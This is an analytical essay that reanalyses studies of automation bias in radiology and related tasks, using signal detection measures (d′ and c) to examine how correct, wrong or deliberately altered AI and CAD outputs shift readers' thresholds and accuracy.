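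The reduction in misses also depends on how often CAD is right. The 29% and 21% are probably averages that give equal weight to the three kinds of cancer image, as Kunar's analysis of variance does. If so, the figures fall to about 20% and 17% when every cancer is counted once, because most of the cancers had a correct box. On the same assumption, and if miss rates for each kind of image stayed the same, people would miss fewer cancers overall with automatic boxes once CAD correctly boxed more than about three-quarters of the cancers. Kunar recommends that clinics show CAD second by default, but these data suggest that the case for doing so weakens as the software improves.

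The later boxes helped even when they were in the wrong place. Students took 1.25 seconds over the first answer and only 0.52 over the second, so they weren't searching the image again. Kunar suggests that they treated the box as a sign that CAD had found something they had missed, and changed their answer to "present". If so, some of those answers would have been right by luck, because the student trusted a box with no cancer in it and never saw the cancer elsewhere in the image. A simpler possibility is that students had already found the cancer before the box could distract them.

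Kunar also discusses whether showing CAD second makes people search less carefully. In an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, people looked at less of the image when they knew CAD would follow than when there was no CAD. Kunar takes the good results in Experiment 2 as evidence against this "safety net" effect. But nobody in Experiment 2 read without CAD, so the students could have searched less carefully than usual and still done better than with automatic boxes.

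### One false-alarm rate for two kinds of box

Kunar reports d′ and c separately for images with a correct box, a misplaced box or no box. A healthy image can't have a correct box, so there are three hit rates but only two false-alarm rates. The values of d′ and c depend on which false-alarm rate is paired with each hit rate, which is the sorting problem again. Kunar gives the correction for rates of 0 and 1 in a footnote but doesn't state the pairing.

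A later experiment from the same laboratory makes the pairing fairly clear. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) compared two groups given different instructions. On images with a correct box, c differed between the groups (p = 0.03), but misses did not. False alarms differed on boxed healthy images but not on unboxed ones. The difference in c can only have come from the boxed healthy images, so Kunar and Watson must have paired those with the correctly boxed cancers to calculate c. The 2022 experiments used the same kinds of image and probably the same pairing.

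If images with correct and misplaced boxes share a false-alarm rate, F cancels out of any comparison between them:

d′(correct) − d′(misplaced) = z(H correct) − z(H misplaced) = 2 × [c(misplaced) − c(correct)]

Kunar concludes that a correct box both improved people's ability to detect cancer and made them more liberal in calling it. Both conclusions describe the same finding, that people called more cancers when the box was on the cancer. In the formulas, that increase raises d′ and lowers c by half as much.

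The extra hits probably do not come from a more lenient threshold for the whole image. Participants could not know whether a box was right until they had examined it, so any leniency it prompted would have applied to both kinds of image. Either the correct box led participants to a cancer they would have overlooked, or they required less evidence inside a box than outside it. Kunar and Watson found some support for the second explanation in an experiment that also included benign lumps. When a box was in the wrong place, participants who had noticed a cancer elsewhere were more likely to call it benign, though Kunar and Watson add that the effect has not appeared in all of their laboratory's experiments. Alberdi and colleagues similarly suggested that readers take the lack of a mark as reassurance.

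Some of the advantage in d′ is also an artefact of the correction for perfect scores. A participant who found all 60 correctly boxed cancers received a hit rate of 0.992, while one who found all 20 cancers with misplaced boxes received 0.975. The first rate adds 0.43 more to d′ than the second, although neither participant missed a cancer.

Comparing boxed with unboxed images gives better evidence of a threshold shift, because it groups the images by what participants saw. In both of Kunar's experiments, c was highest when there was no box. Participants gave more false alarms on healthy images with a box than on those without one, and they missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box. A misplaced box doesn't show where the cancer is, so this pattern fits a lower threshold for any boxed image. Copying would produce the same pattern, because a participant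 who answers "present" whenever a box appears will be right about every boxed cancer, wherever the box is. Kunar recommends that future studies ask participants to click on the cancer, which would show how many hits came from finding it.

### Warning people that the boxes fail

Kunar and Watson tried to reduce the influence of wrong boxes by changing what people knew about them. Each of their three experiments had 40 participants. Half read about the benefits of CAD and half about its drawbacks, and the boxes always appeared together with the mammogram.

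The first experiment used mild messages. One group read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other read that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer. The groups did not differ significantly in misses, false alarms, d′ or c.

The second experiment used much stronger messages. The benefits group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that participants should use them. The costs group read that people rely on the boxes instead of searching properly and that the boxes are often wrong, and then read "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". Half the images contained a cancer. The costs group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and gave fewer false alarms on boxed healthy images, without missing more cancers when the box was right. The groups did not differ on unboxed images.

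The sorting problem matters little here, because Kunar and Watson compared two groups of people on the same kind of image. If the warning had only made people stricter about boxed images, they would have called cancer less often on both the cancer images and the healthy ones. Instead they called it more often on cancer images with misplaced boxes, and their d′ on those images was higher (p < 0.001). They may have searched more of the image, as Kunar and Watson expected, but they did not search for longer. The warned participants, the costs group, averaged 1.60 seconds per image, and the benefits group averaged 1.74. The warned participants may also have copied the boxes less often. Copying lowers d′, so copying less would raise it even if they saw the cancers no better.

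The third experiment repeated the strong messages at 10% prevalence. The costs group again gave fewer false alarms on boxed healthy images (p = 0.005), but this time the groups missed about equally many cancers. Kunar and Watson report that the warning raised d′ and also made people more conservative. As with the correct boxes, both results follow from a single change, because when H stays the same and F falls, d′ must rise and c must rise by half as much. Fewer false alarms with about as many missed cancers is a useful result, but it doesn't show that the warning had two separate psychological effects.

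None of the experiments had a group that read a neutral message, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the praise, which could have made people trust the boxes more than they otherwise would. The praise was also less accurate in the third experiment, where 80% of the boxes were wrong, than in the second, where 43% were. The strong warning combined a fact about CAD with an order to ignore it, so a hospital can't tell from these results whether informing its radiologists about CAD's mistakes would be enough. The mild message, which contained no order, had no effect.

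Even the people told to ignore the boxes followed them to some extent. They missed more cancers when the box was wrong than when it was right, and gave more false alarms when a healthy image had a box. Kunar and Watson think a bright red box captures attention whether or not people want it to, which could explain why a correct box still helped. But attention capture does not fully explain the false alarms, because a box can capture people's attention without changing how suspicious the tissue inside it has to look before they report cancer.

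Later studies looked at other ways of presenting the advice. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found that changing the message of a yes-or-no recommendation affects how well people detect rare cancers. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson in which greater transparency about CAD made decisions worse. Elsewhere, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias.

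### Recommendations and evidence in word puzzles

Removing the recommendation might do more than any warning to keep people's thresholds from shifting. Benk and Miller call a system that gives an answer "recommendation-driven", and one that only helps people examine the evidence for and against an answer "hypothesis-driven". Their unaided participants were strict about accepting a theme, with a c of about 1.16. Among the groups given recommendations, c fell least with plain recommendations (by 0.19) and most with recommendations that included explanations (by 0.34). Adding tools for exploring alternatives to a recommendation did not prevent the shift. People who had the tools without a recommendation had a c only 0.09 lower than the unaided group, and the difference was not significant. However, they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given plain recommendations.

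The contrast between the two designs is less clear than it sounds. Each of these differences has a standard error of 0.06, so plain recommendations differed clearly from no AI help (p = 0.002). But the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is only 0.10, and if its standard error is also about 0.06, the experiment can't reliably distinguish plain recommendations from the tools alone. The evidence against recommendations with explanations is much stronger.

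Each participant judged ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, so the data for any one person are very coarse. Suppose half the themes were present and an unaided participant had a d′ of 1. With a c of 1.16, this person would accept about 25% of the true themes and 5% of the false ones. Lowering c by 0.34 raises those rates to 37% and 9%, which adds less than one "present" answer in ten puzzles. With nearly 60 people in each group, such a small change can be statistically convincing. But many individuals must have had a hit rate or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1, and Benk and Miller do not report how they corrected for this.

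Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". But all the groups remained conservative, and a c of 0.82 is closer to neutral than one of 1.16. If true and false themes were equally common and both kinds of error equally bad, the recommendations moved people in the right direction. In the example, the participant gains about three true themes for each false one. Whether the shift should be called a bias depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the puzzles didn't specify. In their own illustration, where an analyst identifies suspects, a false positive could be much worse than a miss.

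A single c for each group also does not show whether people became more liberal about every puzzle. Suppose the same participant now lowers c by 0.5 when the AI suggests "present" and raises it by 0.5 when it suggests "absent". The AI is right 70% of the time, as in the experiment, and its errors are independent of the person's. The pooled c depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes.

| The AI's wrong answers | Pooled c | Change from working alone |
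|---|---|---|
| Half "present", half "absent" | 1.04 | −0.12 |
| All "present" | 0.78 | −0.38 |
| All "absent" | 1.42 | +0.26 |

The participant behaves identically in all three rows. An AI that recommended "present" too often could by itself account for shifts of the size Benk and Miller found, and they do not report how often theirs did. An even-handed AI also lowers the pooled c somewhat, because the participant starts out so strict that becoming more lenient adds many "present" answers, while becoming stricter removes few. If the shift in each direction were 0.75, the even-handed AI would lower pooled c by 0.25, in the middle of the reported range. The results are therefore compatible with people who adjusted to each recommendation and had no general tendency to answer "present".

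Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had a similar c to those who knew less. However, all of their participants were lay people, some of whom were better at this kind of puzzle. A similar average c also does not show that knowledge gives no protection. That would require evidence that recommendations moved the threshold as far in knowledgeable people as in others.

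### Stable thresholds for people who oversee AI

Benk and Miller's concern about moving thresholds comes partly from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). Laws and ethical guidelines increasingly require a person to supervise AI in high-risk settings, and Vicente and Matute cite the European Union's AI Act as an example. Langer and colleagues argue that this person must above all be able to detect inaccurate or unfair output, and they analyse that ability with signal detection theory. Benk and Miller write that oversight depends on a stable criterion. Someone who demands more evidence of a mistake on some occasions than on others will let some errors through for no good reason.

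Langer's criterion applies to detecting the AI's errors, whereas a radiologist's c applies to detecting cancer. Overruling a flag means calling the case healthy, and overruling an all-clear means calling it diseased. A radiologist who becomes more liberal about calling cancer on flagged scans and more conservative on cleared ones therefore needs more evidence to overrule the AI in both cases. This output-dependent shift in the cancer threshold is a single conservative shift in the threshold for finding an error. If the radiologist instead becomes more liberal on all scans, they overrule fewer flags but more all-clears, so they catch fewer of the AI's false alarms and more of the cancers it missed.

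Using the same cancer threshold whatever the AI's output would be a poor goal, because in Kunar's experiments boxed mammograms had a 26% chance of cancer and unboxed ones had a 3% chance. The argument for stability is more convincing as a warning against drift, in which people gradually stop questioning an AI that has become no more reliable. In Benk and Miller's study, people with plain or explained recommendations lowered their thresholds between training and test, while people without recommendations did not. But participants learned the correct answers during training, so those with recommendations could see that the AI was right more often than not, and they may have been learning how far to trust it.

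## Radiologists shown deliberately wrong AI results

Kunar's volunteers had no medical training, so their responses don't show how far a wrong AI result moves a professional's threshold. This effect is hard to study with a real system, because a good AI makes few mistakes and researchers can't choose which scans it gets wrong. Some teams have therefore invented or altered the AI's output and shown it to radiologists who believed it was genuine.

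### An invented AI for chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay, Dibble and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to look at 90 chest X-rays and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays came from patients with a single lung nodule or mass that a biopsy had shown to be cancer. The other half came from patients whose CT scans showed no nodule or mass.

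The radiologists read all 90 images four times, with at least a month between sessions. They had no AI in the first session, and in each of the other three the experimenter told them they were trying a different AI program, which labelled every image "Normal" or "Abnormal". The programs did not exist. Atalay, a thoracic radiologist, had chosen the labels, which were the same in all three sessions. The labels were right for 78 images and wrong for 12, marking eight healthy patients "Abnormal" and four patients with cancer "Normal". The experimenter said that each program had an area under the ROC curve above 0.85, which was true of the invented labels.

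In two of the AI sessions, the experimenter said that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In the other, he said that the company would delete it. In one of the two sessions where the result was to be kept, a box also marked the most suspicious region of each flagged image.

Six radiologists with one to 14 years of experience took part. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one from the analysis because this reader had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment.

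### Thresholds that moved in both directions

The wrong AI results caused the most errors in the session where they were kept on record and no box marked the suspicious area. The five radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers wrongly labeled as normal, compared with 2.7% when they read without AI. They wanted a CT scan for 86.0% of the healthy patients wrongly labeled as abnormal, compared with 51.4% without AI.

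These two increases are hard to compare as percentages, because moving a threshold by the same amount changes a rate near 50% much more than a rate near 0 or 100%. Converting the rates with the function z puts them on one scale. If only the threshold moved, the change in z is the distance it moved, in standard deviations. The following table applies this conversion to all four kinds of case.

| Cases | Number | Called positive without AI | Called positive with AI (kept, no box) | Change in z |
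|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, falsely cleared | 4 | 97.3% | 67.0% | −1.49 |
| Healthy, correctly cleared | 37 | 22.7% | 10.3% | −0.52 |
| Healthy, falsely flagged | 8 | 51.4% | 86.0% | +1.05 |
| Cancer, correctly flagged | 41 | 88.3% | 95.1% | +0.46 |

The radiologists behaved as if they had raised their threshold by about 1.5 standard deviations when the AI wrongly cleared a cancer, and lowered it by about 1.05 when the AI wrongly flagged a healthy patient. Their answers also moved toward the AI's result when it was right, and in those cases the shift helped them.

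If the AI label changed only the radiologists' threshold, z would change equally for images with and without disease that received the same label. Instead, z changed more than twice as much when the label was wrong as when it was right. So when d′ and c are calculated separately for flagged and cleared images, d′ is lower with AI and c also differs.

| Session | Flagged: d′ | Flagged: c | Cleared: d′ | Cleared: c |
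|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.16 | −0.61 | 2.68 | −0.59 |
| AI kept, no box | 0.57 | −1.37 | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| AI deleted, no box | 0.76 | −1.24 | 1.94 | 0.35 |
| AI kept, with box | 1.15 | −1.44 | 2.14 | 0.25 |

Without AI, the radiologists had almost the same c for the images that the "AI" would later flag as for those it would clear. The images themselves therefore cannot explain the gap in c of 1.78 when the record was kept and no box was shown. This gap is larger than the 1.3 that Bartlett and McCarley found in their students, even though the students' aid was right more often.

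The radiologists' d′ may have fallen because they sometimes copied the label, or because they searched less carefully once they knew the AI's answer. For the cleared images, part of the fall probably comes from how Atalay chose the cases.

The AI misled the radiologists badly on 12 images, but over all 90 images it reduced both misses and false positives. The radiologists missed about 4.9 of the 45 cancers without AI and 3.3 with it (kept, no box), and false positives among the 45 healthy patients fell from about 12.5 to 10.7. Pooled d′ rose from 1.82 to 2.16, while pooled c hardly changed, from −0.32 to −0.37. The AI labels alone had a d′ of 2.27, slightly better than the radiologists who were using them.

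The radiologists also felt no less sure when the AI misled them. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence about the cancers the AI had wrongly cleared was 4.3 without AI and between 4.4 and 4.6 with it. For the healthy patients the AI had wrongly flagged, it stayed close to 3.9. This fits copying the AI or searching less thoroughly slightly better than it fits a stricter threshold, because a radiologist who noticed something doubtful and let it pass only because of a stricter threshold might feel unsure. But the averages include correct readings, which could hide some doubt about the wrong ones.

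### Few cases, chosen after the first reading

Five radiologists each read four cancers, for only 20 readings in total. A miss rate of 2.7% would be about half a reading, so it must be an estimate from the statistical model that Bernstein and colleagues fitted, with a confidence interval of 0.4% to 16.0%. If the radiologists missed one cancer in the 20 readings, the simple miss rate is 5% and the change in z is 1.2 instead of 1.5. The over-call rate is a little more reliable because it is based on 40 readings.

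The choice of cases is a more serious problem for interpreting the misses. Atalay wanted to show that AI could turn right answers into wrong ones, so he looked for images that the radiologists had read accurately as a group in the first session and picked four small or subtle cancers from them. Some of the right answers must have been lucky, and that luck would not fully repeat in later sessions. This regression to the mean would raise the miss rate even if the radiologists ignored the AI.

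The other 41 cancers suggest how much this matters. The radiologists missed 11.7% of those without AI. If that was also their true miss rate for the four selected cancers, the threshold would still have moved by 0.75, about half the original estimate. The selected cancers were subtle, so the true rate may have been higher. At 20%, the shift would be 0.4. The shift would disappear only if the true rate were 33%, in which case the radiologists would have been fortunate to find nearly all of these cancers the first time. A second reading without AI would have settled the question, but the experiment didn't include one.

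Regression to the mean cannot explain the over-calls. Atalay was supposed to pick the eight healthy images from those that the radiologists had read well, but the radiologists had over-called 51.4% of the eight in the first session, compared with 22.7% of the other healthy images. He chose images in which crowded blood vessels or overlapping shadows might pass for a lesion, and these evidently looked suspicious to the radiologists too. If bad luck had contributed to the first over-call rate, the rate should have fallen later. It rose to at least 80% in every session with AI, although the increase in the session with a box was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The evidence that radiologists lowered their threshold for flagged images is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raised it for cleared images, although the shift for cleared images looks larger in the table.

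With AI, the radiologists called more of the flagged healthy images positive and fewer of the cleared ones. The session without AI always came first, but a general change over time would not explain this pattern. A general change in caution would have moved all the rates in the same direction, and getting better at reading these images would not have added errors.

Bernstein and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger in clinics, partly because they gave wrong labels to images that the radiologists usually read correctly. But other features of the experiment could have made the effect larger than in a clinic. The experimenter read each AI result aloud over a video call, which makes it harder to ignore than a label in the corner of a screen. He also told the radiologists that the team would compare their performance with their colleagues', and that the patients were smokers aged 55 to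 75. This probably made them more willing to ask for CT scans even without AI.

### Results that stay on file

A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI may have to explain the decision in court. This gives the radiologist a reason unrelated to the image to agree with the AI, and the reason is stronger if the AI's result stays in the patient's file.

In the sessions without boxes, the radiologists over-called 86.0% of the falsely flagged patients when they expected the AI result to stay on file and 80.5% when they expected the company to delete it (p = 0.03). They missed 33.0% and 26.7% of the falsely cleared cancers, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues varied the order of these two sessions between radiologists, so practice is a less likely explanation here than for other comparisons in the experiment. When the AI was right, whether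 the radiologists expected its result to be kept made no significant difference.

The effect is small: 5.5 percentage points, or about two of 40 readings. When radiologists were told that the AI's results would be kept, they were also told that the team would keep their own answers, so they may have been reacting to that as well. A record might matter more in real practice, where patients can sue. Deleting the AI's results would also prevent anyone from later checking where the AI had gone wrong and whether the radiologist had followed it.

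### Altered categories for mammograms

Radiologists usually report a mammogram with a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). The main categories range from normal to very probably cancer. Two teams tested what happens when an AI suggests the wrong category.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a real AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but the least experienced group did so only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong.

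*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias and considers its internal validity strong because the study compares each radiologist with themselves. But the radiologists saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, and nobody read any of them without AI. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Radiologists often disagree about the exact category, so some of the errors would have happened anyway. The fall from about 80% to 19.8% also includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones.

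In the second experiment, Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues (2026) altered the output of a working AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations in three phases, first alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The team secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, a small enough change to be believable. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%).

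Some of those 65 answers may be coincidence, because a radiologist unsure between two neighbouring categories could have picked the wrong one without help. In another 180 readings, Pesapane's team had the radiologists choose a category before seeing the AI's. In 61 of these (33.9%), a radiologist who had been right at first changed to the AI's wrong category. These changes are better evidence of the AI's influence than the 36.1%, because the first answer shows what the radiologist would have said without it.

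The radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often after committing to an answer as when they saw the advice at once. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller, because only the 36.1% rate for advice seen at once can include errors that matched the AI's by coincidence. These results also cast doubt on the popular remedy of showing the AI's result second, which Kunar recommended. AuntMinnieEurope likewise lists a first reading without AI among the possible safeguards from Pesapane's study.

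### Errors upwards and errors downwards

A single rate that combines suggestions that were too high with those that were too low shows how often radiologists follow the AI, but not whether they move further towards "cancer" than towards "healthy".

Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly the suggestions biased each group's categories. When the suggested category was too high, the score averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Their abstract gives no scores for suggested categories that were too low. AuntMinnieEurope gives only one rate for Pesapane's altered advice, combining both directions.

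Unlike Bernstein's results, neither set can be converted to c, because that would require the number of women on each side of a decision line, such as the point at which a radiologist orders a biopsy. A change of one category matters a great deal if it crosses that line, but hardly at all if it moves a healthy woman from "normal" to "harmless finding".

A count of upward errors can overstate the AI's influence, because radiologists also choose too high a category without following the AI. This was true of most upward errors in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading. The AI had also suggested too high a category in a third of these cases. In 46%, the AI's suggestion was correct, and the radiologists looked at it and then chose a higher category. In another 5%, the AI's suggestion was too low and the radiologists still went too high.

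In the same study, the radiologists spent 113 seconds on the mammograms that they and the AI both rated too high, compared with an average of 79 seconds overall. This also suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain the errors. The radiologists seem to have puzzled over these images before agreeing with the AI, perhaps because the images were difficult.

### Protection from experience

The three groups in Dratsch's experiment did almost equally well when the AI was right, but their results differed widely when it was wrong. Most of them were new to mammography, judging by the average experience reported in Diagnostic Imaging.

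| Group | Readers | Average time in mammography | Right category, AI right | Right category, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A simple model can explain both columns of the table. In this model, radiologists copy the AI's category for some share of the mammograms and otherwise rely on their own judgement, which is equally accurate for both sets of mammograms. The share copied is then the difference between the two percentages in the table, which is 60% for the inexperienced group, 57% for the moderately experienced and 37% for the very experienced. Their own judgement would be right 49%, 57% and 72% of the time, respectively. If so, the groups had similar accuracy when the AI was right because the weaker readers copied it more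 often. The model is crude, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder, but it shows that experience could help both by reducing copying and by making readers more accurate when they don't copy.

The inexperienced radiologists had some reason to copy the AI's results. They gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Those scores may have been roughly accurate for someone in their fifth month of reading mammograms.

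Pesapane's results are in the same direction but much weaker. When radiologists saw the altered advice first, the least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists, and the difference is seven readings out of 60.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* adds the comparison without AI that Dratsch's experiment lacked. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on scans of the brain's blood vessels. Each experience group gave 30 readings of scans with a false alarm from the AI and 30 of the same scans without AI. The inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when they read alone and 23.3% when they saw the false alarm, a shift of 1.07 in z units. This is almost the same shift as for the falsely flagged chest X-rays. Moderately experienced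 readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, a shift of 0.34, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

This seems to contradict the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, in which CAD did the most harm to the best readers. The results may differ because they concern different kinds of error. The aneurysm results and Dratsch's bias scores both concern false alarms, which experienced readers can often dismiss by recognising that the AI has marked a harmless structure. Povyakalo and colleagues studied missed cancers. When an AI clears a scan, it marks nothing for the reader to examine and reject, so knowing what harmless structures look like helps less. If this is right, experience protects readers more against false alarms than against missed findings. Testing this would require an experiment that measures both kinds of error at each level of experience.

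### Boxes and heatmaps

In Bernstein's final session, each flagged image had a thin white box that covered between a sixth and a quarter of one lung. The box surrounded the tumour when the patient had cancer, and when the patient was healthy it surrounded crowded vessels or overlapping shadows that could be mistaken for one.

The radiologists found 97.8% of the correctly flagged cancers with the box and 95.1% without it (p < 0.001). They over-called 80.5% of the falsely flagged patients with the box and 86.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The box raised d′ for flagged images from 0.57 to 1.15, back to its level without AI, but it did not restore the threshold, c, which at −1.44 was if anything slightly more liberal than without the box. So the radiologists were still very ready to call a flagged image abnormal, but they were better at telling tumours from shadows,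 as one would expect if the box showed them where to look.

The effect on cleared images is harder to explain, because these never had a box. The radiologists missed fewer of the falsely cleared cancers in the session with boxes, 20.7% instead of 33.0% (p = 0.04). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the flagged images saved effort, leaving more attention for the cleared ones. That is possible, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each image for the fourth time. The improvement is also only two or three readings out of 20.

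Pesapane's heatmaps appeared to help even more. The team made them with Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a neural network's output. When the radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 17.8% of readings with heatmaps, down from 36.1% without them. When they saw it second, the rate fell from 33.9% to 17.2%.

These figures have the same weakness as Bernstein's box, because the heatmaps came in the last of three phases. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The drop from 65 to 32 readings out of 180 gives an odds ratio of 0.38 for following wrong advice, but the team's adjusted model gives 0.56 (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), a clearly smaller benefit. Adjusting for differences between readers and cases does not usually shrink an effect this much, so the model may have used more data than these counts.

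Altering the category may also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they would be in a clinic. If the team changed the recommendation but left the heatmap as the network produced it, a radiologist might sometimes have seen a bright patch over a mass beside a reassuring category and become suspicious. When the network itself makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and is more likely to support the wrong answer. Pesapane himself warns in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the network found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

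Dratsch's radiologists also had a heatmap that they could turn on and off, as shown in the pictures of the interface that accompany RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced radiologists still chose the wrong category for four-fifths of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare readings with and without the heatmap, so it may have helped a little or made matters worse.

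## Swedish mammogram readers who recalled fewer women with AI

Experiments with invented or altered AI results show how radiologists respond to particular wrong answers. A working AI is mostly right, so its effect on a reader's threshold may only become visible over hundreds of cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three breast radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, first without AI and then with it. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

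Half the mammograms came from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half from women who stayed healthy. Two radiologists read each examination independently, as in Swedish screening. If either flagged it, two of the three radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Six weeks later, the radiologists reread the whole set with Insight MMG, an AI system from Lunit. The system scored each examination from 0 to 100 and marked any spot that scored 10 or more. The team counted an examination score of 40 or more as a flag, so an unflagged examination could still have weak marks. An earlier study had matched this cut-off to the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening.

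### From the counts to d′ and c

Without AI, the radiologists recalled 307 of the 379 women with cancer and 124 of the 379 healthy women.

H = 307 ÷ 379 = 0.810, and z(H) = 0.88

F = 124 ÷ 379 = 0.327, and z(F) = −0.45

d′ = 0.88 − (−0.45) = 1.33

c = −½ [0.88 + (−0.45)] = −0.22

With AI, they recalled 284 of the women with cancer and cleared 326 of the healthy women, which leaves 53 false recalls.

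H = 284 ÷ 379 = 0.749, and z(H) = 0.67

F = 53 ÷ 379 = 0.140, and z(F) = −1.08

d′ = 0.67 − (−1.08) = 1.75

c = −½ [0.67 + (−1.08)] = 0.20

The same steps give values for the AI alone and for the radiologists who read these mammograms in routine screening.

| Reading | Cancers called positive | Healthy women cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) | 2.43 | 0.93 |
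| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) | 2.25 | 0.63 |

(The study's abstract misprints the 373 as 323, which would make the original specificity 85%.)

With AI, the radiologists discriminated better (higher d′) but also became stricter about recalling women (higher c). Sensitivity fell because the added strictness lowered it more than the better discrimination raised it. The rise in d′ alone would have increased sensitivity to 86% and specificity to 75%, while the rise in c alone would have reduced sensitivity to 68% and increased specificity to 81%.

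Sampling error is unlikely to explain either change. Treating the two sessions as separate samples gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the rise in d′ and 0.07 for the rise in c. The assumption of equally wide curves is a bigger concern. If the evidence varied a quarter more among women with cancer than among healthy women, the stricter threshold alone would account for 0.13 of the 0.43 rise in d′. It would account for the whole rise if the evidence varied about three times as much. That is a large difference, but cancers in screening range from obvious to invisible, and the operating points of the AI and the original radiologists both lie close to the ROC curve it implies. The radiologists also graded each examination from 1 to 5, and those grades, split by cancer status, could settle whether the threshold alone explains the rise. Better discrimination still seems the more natural explanation,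 because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists and gave them information they lacked.

The fixed order of the sessions is another problem, because practice with these images, or some memory of them after six weeks, could have raised d′ without any AI. The radiologists also read faster the second time, averaging 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. In an earlier study, reading took longer with AI (72 seconds) than without it (63 seconds), and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues can only speculate about the reason. Someone who stops searching early notices fewer cancers and fewer harmless shadows. Both H and F then fall, which raises the calculated c. Some of the shift may therefore come from shorter searches rather than stricter judgement of what the radiologists saw.

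### The calls that changed

Nearly all the reads that changed between the two sessions went from positive to negative. The first reader made 66 changes in that direction and two in the other, and the second reader made 102 and four. Ordinary inconsistency between readings would have produced changes in both directions.

Of the 168 changes to negative, 111 were right and 57 dismissed a cancer. Not all 57 led to a missed cancer, because the other reader sometimes still flagged the examination. After the consensus discussions, the radiologists with AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. This net loss included 15 invasive cancers of 15 mm or smaller and six larger ones, so the cancers missed under the stricter threshold were not all early.

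The two readers seem to have abandoned similar shares of their positive reads, 21% for the first (66 of 321) and 25% for the second (102 of 404). The published share for the second reader is 41% (102 of 251), but that total seems to leave out 153 examinations that this reader gave the highest grade of suspicion. The study's own breakdown by number of image signs lists 366 positive reads for the second reader. The remaining difference can't be attributed to experience, because the methods describe the second reader as less experienced than the others, while a note to the results describes the same reader as more experienced.

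Of the 168 reads that the radiologists changed from positive to negative, 161 had a grade of 3, the lowest positive grade. They changed only seven of the 309 positive reads graded 4 or 5. This pattern fits a raised threshold, which would change the reads that were only just positive. It fits blind copying less well, although copying would also leave many of the obvious cancers marked positive, because an AI clears fewer of those.

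The radiologists also abandoned a smaller share of positive reads as the number of suspicious signs in the image rose, from 24% with one sign to 19% with two and 4% with three or more. They wrongly dismissed a cancer in only one of the 122 reads with at least three signs. The kind of sign had a less simple effect, as the combined counts for both readers show. An examination with several signs appears in more than one row.

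| Sign | Positive reads without AI | Changed to negative | Cancers among those changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 215 | 17 (8%) | 12 |
| Mass | 518 | 73 (14%) | 29 |
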